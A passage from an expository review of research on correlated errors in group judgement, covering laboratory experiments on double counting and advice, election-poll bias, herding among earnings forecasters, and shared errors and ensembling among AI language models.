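| 10 | 7.75 | 9.9 | 8 | 9.1 |
| 88 | 71.25 | 96.6 | 71.25 | 87.5 |
| 10,000 | 7,232 | 4,888 | 7,232 | 6,200 |
| 46,422 | 38,911 | 25,625 | 38,886 | 30,277 |

In the first two tasks, double counting happened to bring people closer to the truth. Double counting makes answers less reliable but does not bias them. Someone who averages the messages gets the equivalent of 2.3 independent signals from the four signals. Their typical error is about 33 per cent of the true number, compared with 25 per cent for a careful reader.

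Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer on a scale where 0 was the correct answer and 1 was the plain average of the messages. The median participant scored 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with separate signals. Few people who saw overlapping messages scored near 0.68, because most either corrected for the overlap almost completely or ignored it. On average, the group with overlapping messages earned about €2.70 less than the group with separate signals, a difference of almost half the average earnings for accuracy.

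The size of the effect is uncertain. In two other versions of the experiment, which also used overlapping messages but a slightly different procedure, the median scores were only 0.39 and 0.24.

Tripling the rewards made people spend longer on the tasks but did not improve their answers. Drawing attention to the overlap did help. In one version, participants learned about both arrangements and had to check which one applied before each task. This reduced the average score from 0.54 to 0.29. A hint to "think carefully about what the intermediaries do" had a similar effect, although it did not explain the calculation.

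Simplifying the problem helped even more. With only two computers and one report that averaged their signals, the median score was 0.00, but this version was very easy because the report was itself the correct answer. When Enke and Zimmermann kept the two computers but showed four overlapping messages, the average score rose by 0.34, even though one of the messages was still the correct answer. The main difficulty seems to be noticing the overlap rather than doing the arithmetic. This is discouraging for social networks, where people rarely know which friends relied on the same source.

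People sometimes give correlated evidence too little weight. In *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, Hossain and Okui (2019) found that participants overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals but undervalued weakly correlated ones. They show that people who ignore correlation do not necessarily overvalue correlated signals if they also overestimate how precise signals are. Enke and Zimmermann's results may not apply to sources that overlap only slightly, because their intermediaries' reports were strongly correlated, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two.

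### Messages from partisan peers

No one in these two experiments had a reason to mislead anyone. In *Social Networks as a Shortcut to Correct Voting*, Ryan (2011) studied small groups in which people's peers could favour a candidate. A vote was correct if it went to the candidate who would benefit the voter more, counting both qualities that all voters value and policies on which they disagree.

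Outside the laboratory, people choose their friends, so researchers can't easily tell whether friends vote alike because they persuade each other or because they already agreed. In *An Experimental Study of Persuasive Social Communication* (2010), Ryan avoids this problem by assigning people to communication networks.

In Ryan's 2011 experiment, messages from peers helped uninformed independents but not uninformed partisans. This resembles Lee and Hsiao's simulation, in which talk helped independents and misled many partisans. But the simulated independents ignored partisans completely, which real voters may find harder. Ryan found that even informed people let biased messages affect their view of the candidates, which led them to vote incorrectly more often.

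### Experts with unequal audiences

Even honest advice can harm a group if one adviser has too many listeners. Buechel and Mechtenberg tested this in groups of five experts and four non-experts. Each expert received a signal that identified the better of two options 60 per cent of the time, and the non-experts received none. Experts with listeners could recommend an option or stay silent. Everyone could then vote or abstain, and all members earned the same reward if the group chose correctly.

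If the experts follow their signals and the non-experts abstain, the majority is right 68.3 per cent of the time. If all four non-experts follow one expert's advice, that expert controls five of the nine votes, and the other four experts cannot change the result. The group is then right only 60 per cent of the time. The table compares the four networks that 189 participants played in.

| Experts' audiences | Chance of a correct choice if everyone follows honest advice | Recommendations that listeners followed | Chance of a correct choice in the experiment |
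|---|---|---|---|
| None (non-experts abstain) | 68.3% | – | 64.2% |
| Four experts with one listener each | 68.3% | 80% | 64.2% |
| Two experts with two listeners each | 67.1% | 73% | 63.7% |
| One expert with four listeners | 60.0% | 52% | 60.8% |

The figures in the last column are the probability that each group's choice was correct, given all five experts' signals.

Participants seem to have partly understood the danger. Listeners followed the expert with four listeners much less often than experts with one. That expert also stayed silent 35 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for experts with one listener, and seldom recommended the option their signal opposed. Despite these precautions, the groups with one dominant adviser still did worst, though the evidence for this is fairly weak because some groups received better signals than others. After adjusting for that, the loss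 compared with having no communication was only 1.4 percentage points and was not significant at the 5 per cent level.

Groups without communication also fell short of 68.3 per cent, partly because non-experts voted in about 32 per cent of cases despite knowing nothing. When experts had equal audiences, their advice was better than a guess for these voters, which may be why it did no harm overall.

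### Paying individuals or the group

Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, compared two ways of rewarding accurate answers. In groups of four to eight, 141 people marked places on a map of London. On some questions, they saw the group's average position and then answered again. Accurate final answers earned entries in a prize draw, based either on each person's own answer or on the group's average.

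When people earned entries for their own accuracy, seeing the average made their answers more alike and the group's average less accurate. The researchers put the probability of each effect above 99 per cent. When entries depended on the group's accuracy, the researchers found little evidence of either effect, with probabilities of 73 and 69 per cent. However, this difference in the strength of the evidence does not establish that the two reward rules had different effects.

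Bazazi and colleagues attribute the larger group error to the loss of diversity. This explanation is incomplete because, as in the experiments by Becker and colleagues, the group's average changes only if some people move a larger share of the way towards it than others do. Perhaps the people with better answers gave up more of their own view than the others did here, instead of less.

The experiment also shows that honesty and independence can conflict. People who move towards the group's average after seeing it may be honestly reporting a new belief. If they want the group to do well, they may instead repeat their first answer, even if they no longer think it is the best guess. As in the forecasting contest that Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed, a group may benefit when people give their own signals more weight than they would in an honest forecast.

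### Comparing the harm

A second study by Buechel and Mechtenberg gives the best comparison between an honest adviser and a partisan one. Each group had four non-experts, three experts whose signals were right 80 per cent of the time, and four computerised partisans. Two partisans always recommended and voted for one option and two for the other, so their votes cancelled out. Listeners did not know whether their adviser was an expert or a partisan.

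Without communication, the groups had a 79.5 per cent chance of choosing correctly. When one adviser had all four listeners, the chance was 80.0 per cent with an expert adviser and 67.4 per cent with a partisan. If the non-experts had followed every recommendation, the partisan would have decided every vote and the group would have been right only half the time. Part of the 12.6-point gap between expert and partisan advisers comes from the partisans' lack of information, so the gap does not measure the harm an informed liar would do.

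The average with an expert at the centre also includes rounds in which the group did much worse. The group had a 91 per cent chance of choosing correctly when the central expert's signal agreed with most of the experts' signals, but only a 38 per cent chance in the 17 of 83 rounds when it did not. That is worse than the average with a partisan at the centre, although the expert was usually honest.

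The other experiments can't be used to rank shared errors, double counting and dishonesty by the harm they do, because each measured a different outcome. Salahshour and colleagues measured time spent in a wrong consensus, Enke and Zimmermann measured how individuals combined messages, Ryan measured correct votes, and Bazazi and colleagues measured how far a group's average position on a map was from the right place. A common measure would not solve the problem, because the researchers chose how strong to make each fault. Posted errors of up to 50 points would probably have done far more damage than errors of up to 5, and Enke and Zimmermann could have made double counting less harmful by giving A's signal a smaller share of each report.

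## How strongly errors are shared among forecasters, polls and AI models

The researchers in those experiments chose how large each error would be and how many people would share it. Nobody sets these quantities for an election or a company's earnings, but researchers can compare the reports with the outcome once it is known and estimate how much of the error the sources shared.

### Measuring error correlation

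To measure error correlation, a researcher needs many questions that the same sources have answered. The researcher subtracts the true value from each answer to get a list of errors for each source. The error correlation between two sources is the ordinary correlation between their lists. One question is not enough, because two forecasters who both overestimate one quarter's inflation may have relied on the same information or erred separately.

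A constant bias does not affect the correlation between forecasters' errors, because a correlation measures how errors vary around their own averages. If two forecasters are both about 10 points too high on average, but their errors otherwise vary independently, their error correlation is zero. Researchers therefore have to measure bias separately.

The correlation between forecasters' errors is misleading for yes-or-no events. Suppose every event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and two forecasters know this and always say 70 per cent. With outcomes again counted as 1 or 0, both forecasters are 0.3 too low whenever an event happens and 0.7 too high whenever it doesn't. Their errors match on every question, so the correlation is 1, even though neither forecaster has made a mistake and the errors come only from chance in the outcomes.

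Now suppose the forecasters do make mistakes, and that these are independent. On each question, each forecaster is equally likely to be d above or d below the correct probability. The chance in the outcome has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which everyone shares, and each forecaster's own mistakes have a variance of d². The error correlation is therefore

0.21/(0.21 + d²)

The table also gives each forecaster's expected *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

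| Size of each forecaster's mistakes | Brier score of one forecaster | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 5 points | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 10 points | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 20 points | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 30 points | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Better forecasters look more correlated. With a correlation of 0.84, the effective number of sources can never exceed 1.2, but averaging many of these forecasters would still remove all of their mistakes and give the correct 70 per cent every time. The effective number is low because no amount of averaging can predict a chance outcome, not because the forecasters make the same mistakes.

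A researcher who knows how much of the error comes from chance can remove it. If S is the variance of one forecaster's measured errors, ρ is the error correlation and V is the variance due to chance in the outcomes, then the correlation between the forecasters' mistakes is

(ρS − V)/(S − V)

For every row of the table with mistakes, this gives zero, as it should. In practice nobody knows V, but a very good forecaster's Brier score gives a rough idea of it.

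Numerical forecasts of the future have a milder version of the same problem. If a factory burns down in the last week of the quarter, every earlier forecast of the company's earnings will be too high. Questions about settled facts, such as the number of candies in a jar, do not have this problem.

### Polls of the same election

Election polls are useful for measuring shared error because several firms poll the same contest and the count then gives the true value. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls, all from the last three weeks of a campaign, with the results of 608 state-level elections in the United States between 1998 and 2014. It defined a poll's error as the Republican share of two-party support in the poll minus the Republican share of the two-party vote.

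A poll's published margin of error usually covers only sampling error, which comes from chance in who ends up in the sample. The table compares the actual errors with what sampling alone would produce.

| Election | Polls | Typical error (points) | Typical error from sampling alone | 95% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 1,646 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% |
| Governor | 1,079 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% |
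| President, by state | 1,496 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% |

Over all the polls, the typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins imply.

Polls can have large errors without sharing them. Each poll could be unusually noisy for its own reasons, such as a complicated weighting scheme, and averaging the polls would then remove most of the excess error. To check this, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared the average of the real polls for each election with averages of simulated polls. Even when the simulated polls had twice the normal sampling variance, the real averages were further from the election results than the simulated ones, particularly in elections for senator and governor.

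They then fitted a model that divides each poll's error into a part common to all polls of that election and a part specific to that poll. The common part averaged about 2 points, ignoring direction. They call it "election-level bias", but it behaves like the shared error c in the earlier formula. It favoured Republicans in some elections and Democrats in others, and roughly cancelled out across all of them.

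These figures give a rough estimate of the error correlation. If the shared errors follow a bell curve, an average size of 2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5. The square of 2.5 is about half the square of 3.5, the typical error of a single poll, so two polls of the same election have an error correlation of about 0.5. Averaging any number of such polls is then at most about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. With seven polls, roughly the number per election in the data, averaging would reduce the typical error from 3.5 points to 1.3 if the errors were independent, but only to about 2.7 with a correlation of 0.5.

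The correlation between polls' errors probably differs by type of election. In the presidential polls, sampling accounts for nearly two-thirds of the squared error, so shared error could make up little more than a third. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that turnout may be easier to predict in presidential elections and that polling firms may poll them more carefully.

The firms probably have a common error because they share methods and difficulties. More than 90 per cent of the people pollsters contact don't respond, and if supporters of the trailing candidate become less willing to answer, every firm will underestimate that candidate. Pollsters also use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote, so a surprising turnout can mislead them all. Asking more people doesn't help with either problem. *Survey Statistics*, a 2026 series on a Columbia University statistics blog, uses the example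 of an October 2012 Tennessee poll of 609 people. Sampling gives a poll of that size a typical error of about 2 points. With ten times as many respondents, this would fall to about 0.6, but the error from people who refuse to answer would stay the same.

Late changes of mind could also look like a shared error, since no poll can record a decision that a voter hasn't made yet. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues examined this with a second set of 7,040 polls from the last 100 days of campaigns. Polls taken a month before an election were about as accurate as those taken a week before, which suggests that late swings were usually small. A swing in the final day or two would still be hard to detect.

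According to *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017), which extends the same model, the common error in polls was much larger in 2016 than in the previous presidential elections, and undecided voters account for a sizeable part of the increase. For example, if two candidates have 45 per cent each and 10 per cent of voters are undecided, a poll that leaves out the undecided voters shows a tie. If those voters then split seven to three, the result is 52 to 48, and every poll that left them out has the same 2-point error in each candidate's share.

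Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, describe the polling in both 2016 and 2020 as a historic miss. They also warn that typical estimates of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between the poll and the election, so a precise figure for any one election should be treated with some caution. Still, the two large misses suggest that the 2.5-point figure for presidential polls is too low for more recent contests. Selb, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls*, have adapted the model, which separates common from individual error, to 5,240 polls of German national elections.

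### Forecasters working separately

Professional forecasters can share most of their error without seeing one another's forecasts. Douven (2026) notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that a crowd's advantage over a randomly chosen forecaster is often modest. He cites two reanalyses of professional forecasts described in the first section, one by Reia and Fontanari and one by Siqueira Neto and Fontanari.

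Their figures imply a high correlation. In the larger one, averaging about 35 forecasts cut the average miss only from about 22 per cent to about 20. If the errors had been independent and unbiased, averaging would have cut it to less than 4 per cent. Assuming no constant bias, the errors would need a correlation of about 0.8 for averaging to help so little.

Much of that number may come from economic surprises that none of the economists could have foreseen, so it does not show that they reasoned alike. Such surprises affect a numerical forecast as chance affects a yes-or-no outcome. Whether the shared error comes from surprises or from similar reasoning makes little difference to someone who needs to know next year's growth, since the average is unreliable either way. It matters to someone deciding whether to recruit economists with different training, because that could reduce shared mistakes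 but not the effect of surprises.

### Forecasters who look at one another's forecasts

Estimize, the earnings website described earlier, recorded which pages its users opened, so Da and Huang could separate forecasts by people who had looked at the page listing other users' forecasts from forecasts by people who had not. Their main data cover 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements by 2,516 users, about a third of whom were financial professionals.

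They treat each forecast f as a mixture of the user's private signal y and the current consensus c:

f = ky + (1 − k)c

Let h be the value of k that would make the individual forecast most accurate. If users give their own signals more weight than h, forecasts above the consensus tend to be too high and forecasts below it too low. The slope in Da and Huang's regression of forecast errors on distance from the consensus is 1 − h/k. It was 0.42 for users who had not opened the page and 0.15 for those who had. The first group therefore gave their signals about 74 per cent more weight than was best for their own accuracy, and the second about 18 per cent more.

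Looking at the page thus brought users closer to the weight on private signals that is best for an individual. The forecasts of users who looked had errors about 0.7 cents per share smaller than other users' forecasts of the same earnings, or 0.3 cents smaller after adjusting for differences between users. But the excess weight on private signals had helped the group, as in the forecasting contests that Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed, because it put more independent information into the consensus.

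Da and Huang estimate that the consensus is 3.8 cents less accurate when everyone has looked than when nobody has. That is a large effect compared with the consensus's median error of 3 cents. But the estimate is an extrapolation, because on average only 36 per cent of the forecasts for an announcement came from people who had looked, and for 99 per cent of announcements the share was no more than about 76 per cent.

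They also averaged each group's forecasts for each announcement. The average from users who had not looked was more accurate 59 per cent of the time. Part of this advantage may come from group size, because a typical announcement had 20 forecasts, about 13 of them from users who had not looked. If all the errors were independent and equally large, the average of 13 forecasts would beat the average of 7 about 60 per cent of the time, even if looking had no effect.

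The randomised experiment in 2015 avoids this problem. Da and Huang matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by another user who could see the page, to compare equal numbers. The blind forecasts were individually less accurate, but their average was more accurate. The pilot described earlier had a ten to two split. If blind and revised forecasts gave equally good averages, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. The consensus also became more accurate in the year after the site switched to blind forecasting, although other changes that year could have contributed.

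Some users attracted much more attention than others. Da and Huang measured influence by applying PageRank to records of who viewed whose forecasts, and found that influential users were no more accurate than the rest. When these users forecast above the consensus, the final consensus tended to rise. If they did so while the company's share price was falling, the final consensus was usually less accurate, because later forecasters followed their optimism.

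Adjodah, Leng and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions*, also found that crowds were less accurate when their members relied more on one another. Over seven rounds, 2,037 finance professionals predicted the price of gold, oil or a share index. Each person made a prediction, saw a chart of other people's predictions and one of past prices, and then predicted again. The researchers inferred from how the prediction changed which chart the person had relied on more.

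Groups of predictions that relied on other people were less accurate on average, but their accuracy varied less from round to round. An investor who fears one disastrous forecast more than several mediocre ones might reasonably prefer these groups. In the last week before Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, predictions that relied on other people were also more accurate.

This evidence is weaker than that from the Estimize experiment. Everyone saw both charts, so people who relied on others may have differed from the rest in skill or caution. Seven rounds are also too few to measure variability well, and the finding about the British vote is based on only 52 pairs of predictions about a single price.

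### Shared errors in AI models

Someone who wants several opinions can ask AI language models from different companies. The models may still share errors, because their developers train them on much of the same text and by similar methods.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, whose questions mostly had ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

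Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would probably also agree more than a third of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. That may partly be because they fail mainly on the most misleading questions. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since every model that gave the right answer would be counted as making the same error.

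Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model to rank real résumés, about 20 per cent got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the models' agreement may not all have been error, but an applicant whom one model underrated was less likely to get a fair rating from another.

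In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

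An answer counted as correct if it was the most common one among 100 people, who sometimes divided almost evenly. On those questions, nine sensible judges could all choose the slightly less popular answer, which would look like a shared error. Such near-ties don't explain most of the correlation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent judges on questions where at least 80 people agreed. Kohli's comparison with people is less convincing. Kohli estimated that a human panel would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges by drawing ten answers at random from the 100 for each question. Each simulated judge therefore combined answers from different people, so the method could not detect whether particular people tend to make the same mistakes.

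Copies of a single model share almost all of their error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 relatively small models for rough estimates of numerical quantities. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two answers from different models. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. The 30 answers to each question varied independently around the model's usual answer, but that usual answer was itself wrong.

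### Yes-or-no forecasts by AI models

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation between different models. Three models from different companies gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three act as "a single oracle with noise". But Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome from the stated probability, so the correlation also reflects chance in the outcomes, which affects all three models' errors.

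If all of the Metaculus community's error came from chance, the correction given earlier lowers the correlation between the models' errors from 0.77 to about 0.5. Three models are then equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, instead of 1.2. This calculation uses the models' average error variance of about 0.16 and the Brier score of 0.084 for the community, whose combined forecasts were much better than the models'.

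This estimate is uncertain in both directions. Some of the community's error came from avoidable mistakes, so chance contributed less than 0.084 and the true correlation may be higher. But the models could not search for news that the human forecasters had read, so some outcomes were much harder for them to predict. Missing the same news would make the models' errors match even if they reasoned differently. In that case, asking a second model would help little, but giving the models a search tool might help a great deal.

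The models' bias is better evidence of a shared error. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Random variation in the outcomes largely averages out over 568 questions, so it can't easily explain errors that large in the same direction.

Spiro compares the correlation of 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which Spiro attributes to earlier research by Mannes and colleagues. The people answering these Metaculus questions are very unlikely to have had correlations that low. By the error formula, a large crowd with a correlation of 0.3 and no constant bias could score 0.084 only if its typical member scored about 0.28, which is worse than always saying 50 per cent. The human range must therefore come from a different kind of task or a different measure. A fair comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

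AI errors could also spread to people who consult the models. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models later produced, but no more than one would expect if forecasters were learning the truth. The result is inconclusive because the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

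### Gains from combining models

Models with correlated errors can still be worth combining, particularly with well-chosen weights. Douven asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. The main test used 94 questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. The plain average of the 15 had a Brier score of 0.313. Douven then used 160 older questions to fit a formula that weights each model separately, which scored 0.241 on the 94 newer questions, better than any single model.

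The formula gave nine models negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. It also tended to give larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were least like the other models' errors, while a model's accuracy had little effect on the size of its weight.

The achievement is smaller than it sounds, because always forecasting 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, better than the plain average and every individual model. Some of the improvement may come from making the forecasts less extreme rather than from combining knowledge. A much simpler formula, which used only two of the models and can only give probabilities between 27 and 73 per cent, scored 0.243 on the same questions.

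Models can also improve one another's answers by discussing them. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) adapted the small-group discussions described earlier for three small models from different companies. The models counted discs in a jar, rated scientific papers, looked for sabotage in records of another AI system's work, and forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup. On all four tasks, the answer they agreed on was more accurate than the average of their first answers. For the discs, the squared error on a logarithmic scale fell by 16 per cent.

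Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion on the two tasks where the researchers tested them. These groups had the same chance to exchange messages and reconsider as the mixed groups did, so extra computation alone doesn't explain why the mixed groups improved. Fortuna and Bertalanič similarly found that debate among copies removed most of their disagreement but left their shared error unchanged.

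On three of the four tasks, the average of the best model's separate answers was more accurate than the mixed group's average. Google's model was the best at counting discs and forecasting football but the worst at rating papers, where Anthropic's was the best. The group would have been a better choice than a model picked at random, but a user who already knew which model suited the task would have done better to rely on it alone.
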